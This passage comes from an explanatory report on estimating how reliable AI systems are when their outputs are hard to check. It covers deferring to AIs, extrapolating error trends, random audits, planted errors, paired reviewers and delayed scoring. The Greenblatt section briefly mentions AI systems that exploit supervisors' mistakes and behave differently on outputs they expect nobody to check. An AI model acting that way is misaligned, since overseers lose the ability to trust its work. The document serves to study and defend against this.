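He is more worried about conceptual research, where people have no experiment or formal proof to settle a question and can only think and argue about it. His examples include philosophy, forecasts of the distant future, and overall strategies for making AI safe. People have made some progress in these fields but have disagreed persistently, so a grader's approval is weak evidence that a conclusion is right. An AI system could therefore have an excellent record in empirical research and still give poor conceptual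 advice, because experiments would have corrected its mistakes only in the empirical work.

Carlsmith proposes using the easier kind of research to help with the harder kind. AI systems that are good at experiments could run many of them to find out which evaluation methods work, what happens inside models and how models behave in unfamiliar conditions. This would give researchers some of the understanding that physicists had of their detectors. Evidence about what causes a model's errors would then support trust in its conceptual work, even though nobody could check that work directly.

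Carlsmith's proposal aims for AI systems that match the best human experts at alignment research, which is a narrower target than superhuman research. He thinks work at this level is much easier to evaluate than work far beyond it. He notes that a large team of ordinary online workers would probably struggle to evaluate new research in string theory, a highly mathematical branch of physics, even if the job were divided into small parts. Specialists might struggle in the same way if an AI system produced string theory far beyond their own.

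### Deciding when to defer

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt considers a more extreme situation, in which developers defer to AI systems for nearly all the work of managing the risks of AI, including building their own successors and making strategic decisions. He does not think this would be safe if rushed, and would much prefer to have more time, but he thinks it may be the best option left if developers run out of time.

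The AI systems would then have to do good work on tasks that people could not have checked in training or testing. Greenblatt suggests that researchers could gather evidence by testing the systems in a field that people understand better, while keeping that field's results out of the training data. They could also give the systems smaller pieces of the real work, or ask them to reproduce unpublished research. A system that can tell which outputs people will check may behave differently on the rest, but Greenblatt assumes developers have dealt with this problem separately.

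When testing an AI system on long projects, the length of the work is less of an obstacle than evaluating the result. If the system works 50 times as fast as a person, a test lasting a few weeks can cover years of human work. Greenblatt estimates that developers could run a test a fifth as long as the real project, so they would have to extrapolate only fivefold. But if the work consists of difficult conceptual reasoning, people might need many months or years to judge it.

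One of Greenblatt's suggestions is to train a system with deliberately poor supervision, then evaluate it with the best supervision available. If the system has learned to exploit its supervisors' mistakes, the better evaluation should reveal this. Researchers could repeat the test with different levels of supervision and task difficulty, and plot how the system's conduct changes as tasks become harder to check. If conduct depended little on the quality of supervision, they would have some reason to expect similar conduct on tasks that nobody can supervise well. Greenblatt doubts that the measurements would be so tidy, and does not expect such tests to provide a high level of assurance.

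He also recommends deferring to AI systems that are only slightly more capable than the job requires. Such systems are less dangerous, and their work is closer to what people can evaluate, so trusting it requires less extrapolation.

### Extrapolating a trend in errors

An ordinary track record may already contain a trend like the one Greenblatt wants to measure. Suppose people sort a system's outputs into four equal-sized bands, from easiest to hardest to check, and find error rates of 1%, 3%, 7% and 15%. The average is 6.5%, so the system appears to be right 93.5% of the time. But each rate is twice the previous one plus one percentage point, and if the pattern continues, the next band will have an error rate of 31%.

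If people mostly checked outputs that were easy to check, the average error rate would be even lower, but the error rate within each band would stay the same, and so would the forecast for the next band.

Four numbers can fit more than one pattern, however:

| How the trend continues | Error rate in the next band |
|---|---|
| Along the straight line that best fits all four bands | 18% |
| With another rise of 8 points, the same as the last | 23% |
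| With twice as many steps in each output, each with a 1% chance of error | 27.5% |
| By doubling and adding one point | 31% |

All four forecasts are far above 6.5%, so the average is a poor guide to the next band whichever pattern is right. The 31% forecast is much less certain than that conclusion. If people had checked 200 outputs in the fourth band, the margin of error on its 15% would be about five points either way. Doubling that rate doubles the margin, so the forecast would run from about 21% to 41% even if the rule were correct. The rule must also fail by the seventh band, because it gives 63% for the sixth and an impossible 127% for the seventh.

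The third forecast has a better basis than the others because it comes from a cause of error. Suppose each output is an argument with several steps, and each step independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that an argument contains an error is:

**error rate = 1 − 0.99^(number of steps)**

Arguments of 1, 3, 7 and 16 steps would then have error rates of about 1%, 3%, 7% and 15%, as in the four bands. Longer arguments would also take more work to check, because a reviewer has to go through every step. If the next band contains arguments of 32 steps, its error rate should be 27.5%. Someone who has confirmed that mistakes occur at this rate per step, and that the new arguments differ only in length, has a good reason to extrapolate.

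The forecast fails if the next band introduces a new cause of error. The 32-step arguments might also depend on a judgment that no data cover, and the error rate could then be much higher than 27.5%. It could also be lower than the trend suggests if outputs become harder to check for a reason unrelated to mistakes. An eclipse prediction for 2130 would belong in a band that is very hard to check, since checking it takes more than a century, but it might be more reliable than anything in the band that is easiest to check.

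Reviewers also have to catch the same share of errors in every band. If they catch every error in the bands that take little effort to check but only half of those in the fourth, the fourth band's true error rate is 30%, not the recorded 15%, and errors rise much more steeply across the bands than the record shows. Reviewers are likely to miss more errors in the outputs that take the most effort to check if they find those outputs hard to understand.

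Extrapolation is therefore safest for outputs that take somewhat more effort to check and can go wrong in the same ways. An output that would take twice as long to review fits in the next band. But the trend gives no particular error rate for an output that nobody knows how to review, because there is no measure of checking effort to place it on the scale.

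## How should outputs be sampled and checked to make a record more informative?

Most track records come from whatever outputs people happened to check, and nobody measured how many errors the reviewers missed. People who plan the checking in advance can choose a more representative sample of outputs and test how many errors reviewers catch.

### Random audits

In a random audit, auditors choose outputs at random and check every one they pick, however hard that is. If they skip the outputs that are hard to check, the audit has the same bias as an ordinary record.

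Suppose an audit of 300 outputs finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%. The auditors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Statisticians call the general version the rule of three. When n random checks find no errors:

**highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n**

One error in 300 checks raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, and auditors would need about 470 checks in total to bring it back down.

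The limit applies to the outputs as a whole. If one output in 50 is hard, 300 random draws will include about six hard ones, and finding no errors among six shows only that the error rate on hard outputs is below 39%. To lower that limit to 1%, auditors need 300 hard outputs, which they could get by making about 15,000 draws from the whole collection or 300 from a list of the hard ones. If they oversample the hard group, they must weight each group by its true size when calculating the overall error rate.

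Oversampling some groups of answers makes the estimate of overall accuracy less precise. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on a multiple-choice test on which it had scored 80.54%. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence and drew a random sample from each group. With 200 checks, the estimated accuracy was typically off by 2.46 percentage points when they sampled groups in proportion to their size, and by 4.56 points when they sampled equal numbers from each. Equal sampling puts many checks into small groups that hardly affect the average. But someone who plans to rely on a system's answers to the hardest questions may prefer more checks of those answers, even if the overall estimate is less precise.

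An audit can greatly change a headline figure. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) describes an AI system that searched 19,405 research papers for models that use legally regulated data. A reviewer who could not see the AI's labels checked a sample of 1,000. The paper then cut the AI's count of regulated data uses by more than half, multiplying it by 0.415.

The main cost is expert time. At an hour each, 300 checks would take one specialist almost two months. An AI judge is cheaper, but people must first measure its mistakes against human verdicts. Choi and colleagues then correct for those mistakes by rearranging the formula for recorded accuracy:

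**true accuracy = (share of all outputs accepted − share of incorrect outputs accepted) ÷ (share of correct outputs accepted − share of incorrect outputs accepted)**

If the judge accepts most answers whether they are right or wrong, the divisor is small, so small errors in measuring the judge cause large errors in the result. Choi and colleagues tried 56 pairings of a judge with a model, and even on favourable assumptions, only six needed fewer human verdicts than a direct random audit. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it would have required four times as many human verdicts as a direct audit.

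Random audits measure errors but remove few of them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and reviewers can check 200. A random 200 would include about ten of the errors, leaving 40 among the 800 unchecked answers, which is still 5%. If reviewers checked the 200 most doubtful answers instead and caught 30 errors, only 2.5% of the unchecked answers would be wrong. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the general formula:

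**error rate among the unchecked = overall error rate × (1 − share of errors caught) ÷ (1 − share of outputs checked)**

Checking doubtful answers is better for users, but it makes the system look less accurate than it is (30 wrong out of 200) and misses errors in answers that look sound. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) combine this with random checks. Auditors check every output whose confidence score is below a threshold, plus a small random share of the rest, and a program adjusts the threshold as errors turn up. The method guarantees a limit on the share of errors that escape review, provided the auditors are always right. This guarantee is weak when errors are rare. If auditors check a random 1% of the confident outputs, the guarantee is meaningless until the system has made more than 100 errors. For rare errors, Gibbs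 and colleagues offer another version, which limits unreviewed errors as a share of all outputs.

When auditors draw an output that nobody can check, they can only record it as unresolved, but counting these outputs shows how common they are. Auditors also count only the errors they notice. If they notice half, an audit of 300 outputs that finds no errors shows that the error rate is below 2%, rather than below 1% as it would if they noticed every error.

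### Are better models harder to audit?

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, argues that "better models are harder to audit". The main theorem concerns calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. Wang shows that if people check m outputs from a model with error rate ε, the best possible estimate of its calibration error can be off by roughly:

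**(L × ε ÷ m)^(1/3)**

Here L limits how sharply the gap between confidence and accuracy can change from one confidence level to the next.

According to this formula, as a model improves, the estimate becomes more precise in absolute terms but less precise relative to the error rate. With L = 1 and 14,042 checked answers, the limit for a model that is wrong 16% of the time is 2.3 percentage points, which is a seventh of its error rate. For a model that is wrong 2% of the time, the limit is 1.1 points, which is more than half of its error rate.

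The same is true of plain accuracy, which is what a track record reports. The approximate numbers of random checks are:

| True error rate | Checks for a margin of 1 percentage point | Checks for a margin of half the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5,200 | 80 |
| 4% | 1,500 | 370 |
| 1% | 380 | 1,500 |

Whether a better model is harder to audit therefore depends on what the auditors want to know. Suppose a buyer requires an error rate below 1%. If a model's true rate is 0.01%, 300 random checks have a 97% chance of finding no errors, which would be enough to show that the model meets the standard. If the true rate is 0.9%, showing this would take more than 20,000 checks. Wang's claim holds when auditors want to know how small a tiny error rate is. By the rule of three, it takes 3,000 clean checks to show that a rate is below 0.1% and 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01%.

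The number of checks needed rises faster for calibration. If the error rate falls tenfold, auditors need 100 times as many checks to keep the same relative precision, or ten times as many if they can choose the confidence levels at which to check.

All these numbers hold only if the auditors recognise an error when they see one. A better model may be harder to audit because its remaining errors are the ones reviewers tend to miss.

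### Planted errors

People can measure how much reviewers miss by hiding known errors in the material they review. Suppose someone plants 50 errors, and the reviewers catch 40 of them and also find 12 real ones. They caught 80% of the planted errors. If real errors are as easy to catch, the 12 they found are about 80% of the total:

**estimated real errors = real errors found ÷ share of planted errors caught = 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15**

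About three real errors remain. With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from 66% to 90%, which would put the total number of real errors between 13 and 18.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) reports figures that allow this calculation for published AI research. An AI checker caught 60% of 90 planted mistakes. In a sample of 60 papers, people confirmed 263 of the mistakes it reported. Dividing 263 by 0.6 gives about 438 mistakes, so the checker would have missed about 175.

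Planted errors can also show that a respected check is weak. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 study in which researchers added eight errors to a paper and no reviewer found more than five. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a larger study in which hundreds of medical reviewers each read papers with nine major planted errors and found three or fewer on average.

The calculation underestimates the total if planted errors are easier to catch than real ones. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, tested this with 12 AI models that reviewed code for computer chips. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 9 of 504 planted errors and 28 of 504 real ones made by AI code generators. An estimate based on the planted errors would therefore have been about 9 undetected real errors, when there were 28. Mahmud's explanation is that a planted error often changes a single visible symbol, whereas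 a real one is surrounded by code that looks right. Errors planted in prose can stand out too. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), human raters thought 34% of a sample of planted contradictions did not fit the neighbouring sentences.

The catch rate also depends on which errors someone plants. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted errors in ten psychology papers, but the first set was too easy for AI models. Of 100 subtler errors, the best system caught 71 and all 11 systems together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all omissions, such as a missing statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. Litvak suggests estimating each kind of error separately, so that if reviewers catch a tenth of one kind, ten times as many probably exist as they found. Litvak notes that this doesn't work for a kind that nobody catches.

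A single catch rate can mislead even when reviewers catch some errors of every kind. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 scientific papers. One AI system caught 61% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, but it caught 91% of the numerical errors and 27% of the citation errors. If that system found 12 real citation errors, dividing by its overall catch rate would give an estimated total of about 20, while dividing by its citation rate would give about 45.

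Reviewers can score well on planted errors by objecting to nearly everything. In Mahmud's study, GPT-4.1 rejected 98% of the faulty designs but also 59% of the correct ones. Auditors therefore need to include some correct outputs in the test and confirm each reported error before counting it.

Anyone who plants an error must know that the change makes the output wrong. In a long-term strategy that nobody can evaluate, they could plant an arithmetic error, but they could not be sure that a strategic judgment they planted was bad.

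### Two independent reviewers

Auditors can also estimate the number of missed errors by comparing two reviewers' findings. Suppose reviewer A finds 20 errors, reviewer B finds 15 without seeing A's list, and 10 errors are on both lists. B found half of A's 20 errors, so B probably catches about half of all errors, and B's 15 imply a total of 30:

**estimated errors = A's finds × B's finds ÷ finds in common = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30**

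Together they found 25 different errors, so about five remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's use in software inspection to 1992.

The estimate assumes that B is as likely to catch an error that A missed as one that A caught. Usually some errors are harder for everyone to catch, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose a document contains 20 obvious errors, of which each reviewer catches 90%, and 40 subtle ones, of which each catches 10%. On average each reviewer will find 22 errors, with 16.6 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 29, less than half the true total of 60.

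The estimate can also be too high. If A concentrates on the mathematics and B on the citations, their lists will hardly overlap, however thorough they are. False finds also raise the estimate, because they lengthen one reviewer's list but rarely appear on the other's. If 5 of A's 20 finds were not errors, the estimate should have been 15 × 15 ÷ 10 = 22.5 instead of 30.

Takamatsu and colleagues isolated the effect of false finds using the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They made two lists of the times one file uses something defined in another. The list from the compiled proof was complete, and 81.8% of the uses reported by a text search were real. The formula gave 1.22 times the true number, which is 1 ÷ 0.818. A complete list guarantees this result, so it does not show how well the method works with two imperfect reviewers.

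Two runs of the same AI reviewer are not independent. When Mahmud had three models judge each design five times, each model gave the same verdict all five times on 93% to 94% of the items. Different models are more likely to miss different errors, which is why Litvak's systems together caught many more than the best one did alone. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that different models still tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are highly accurate or come from the same developer. If two AI reviewers tend to miss the same errors, their lists will overlap too much, and the estimate of missed errors based on that overlap will be too low.

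*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) examines one way to expose shared mistakes. Researchers give models a claim and its logical opposite. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. But if two models both accept the false claim and reject the true one, they agree and neither contradicts itself, so the test doesn't detect their error.

Both methods therefore depend on the same sort of resemblance as a track record does. Planted errors are informative if real errors resemble them, and comparing reviewers is informative if the errors both missed resemble the ones they found.

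### Delayed confirmation

Some outputs that nobody can check today will be checkable later. A developer can log them now, with the date and the system's stated confidence, and score them when events or better tools settle the question. The developer has to log every output of a given kind before anyone knows the results, or people could leave out the failures.

Keeping a log takes little effort, but the results may arrive too late to be useful. By the time a five-year forecast can be checked, the developer will probably have replaced the system that made it.

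The outputs that are settled first may also be unrepresentative. Suppose a system forecasts that each of 100 events will happen within ten years, and 60 of them do, spread evenly over the decade. A correct forecast is confirmed as soon as its event happens, but most of the wrong ones cannot be proved wrong until the deadline. After five years, 30 forecasts have come true and perhaps none has failed, so the record is 30 out of 30, even though the final success rate will be 60%.

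Other outputs can fail early but take a long time to confirm. One counterexample can refute a mathematical conjecture in an afternoon, while a proof may take decades, so a system's early record on conjectures may understate how often it is right. A better tool will probably settle the outputs closest to what people could already check.

Auditors can avoid the problem with forecasts by waiting until the deadline for the whole group has passed. Until then, they can report bounds on the final accuracy. If 30 of 100 forecasts have been confirmed and the other 70 are still open, the final accuracy could be anywhere from 30% to 100%.

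Developers often make no plan to collect later results, even in medicine. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of documents for 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States. Only 62 (9.0%) included a study to track the device's performance after release.

Waiting also does not help with outputs that no event will ever settle, such as much economic policy advice.

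### Verification Coverage

Konrad and colleagues propose a reporting standard called Verification Coverage. Despite its name, it does not measure the share of outputs that people checked. It records whether a particular use of an AI system meets six conditions:

- The use falls within a domain for which someone has authorised the system.
- Someone can check the outputs, for example by formal proof, by experiment or through an institution such as a court.
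- Someone monitors the system for failures after its release.
- A named party is responsible for it.
- People whom it affects can obtain reasons and appeal.
- The operator has set out when and how to restrict or withdraw it.

Konrad and colleagues would withhold authorisation from a use that fails any one of the six, however well it does on the others. In a field where nobody can check the outputs, they would let a system advise a named person but not make important decisions by itself. This helps protect against verification bias, because uncheckable outputs count against the system instead of dropping out of its record. But the person may not be able to judge the advice, as Recchia and colleagues found with GPT-4's answers on unfamiliar subjects.

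The six conditions are also too coarse to replace an accuracy record. A company that checks 1% of its system's outputs and one that checks 90% could both meet all six, and a buyer would still not know how often either system is wrong.

### An example of a fuller report

A buyer also needs to know how many times the system tried, how many outputs of each difficulty people checked, how they chose them, and how good the checks were. The table gives this information for the system in the first worked example, which has now produced ten times as many answers:

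| | Cheap to check | Needs an expert | Nobody can check yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 6,050 | 3,150 | 1,200 |
| Answers given | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Answers checked, chosen at random | 300 (5%) | 600 (20%) | 0 |
| Method of checking | Automatic tests | One specialist; another confirms each error | None |
| Errors confirmed | 6 (2%) | 72 (12%) | Unknown |
| Planted errors caught | 50 of 50 | 40 of 50 | Not tested |
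| Estimated accuracy, with 95% range | 98% (96% to 99%) | 85% (81% to 89%) | Unknown |
| Logged for later scoring | None | None | 250 due by the end of 2028; 750 with no date |

The specialists found errors in 12% of the answers they checked. Because they caught only 80% of the planted errors, the estimated error rate for that group is 12% ÷ 0.8 = 15%.

About 8,430 of the 9,000 checkable answers, or 93.7%, are correct, and the bounds for all 10,000 are still 84.3% and 94.3%. If the company simply pooled its 900 checks, it would report 91.3%, which is too low for the checkable answers because the auditors oversampled the harder group.

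A buyer who will mainly ask expert-level questions should look at the 85% figure. It is too high if the real errors were harder for the specialists to spot than the planted ones, so the company should also publish the planted errors and say which ones the specialists missed.
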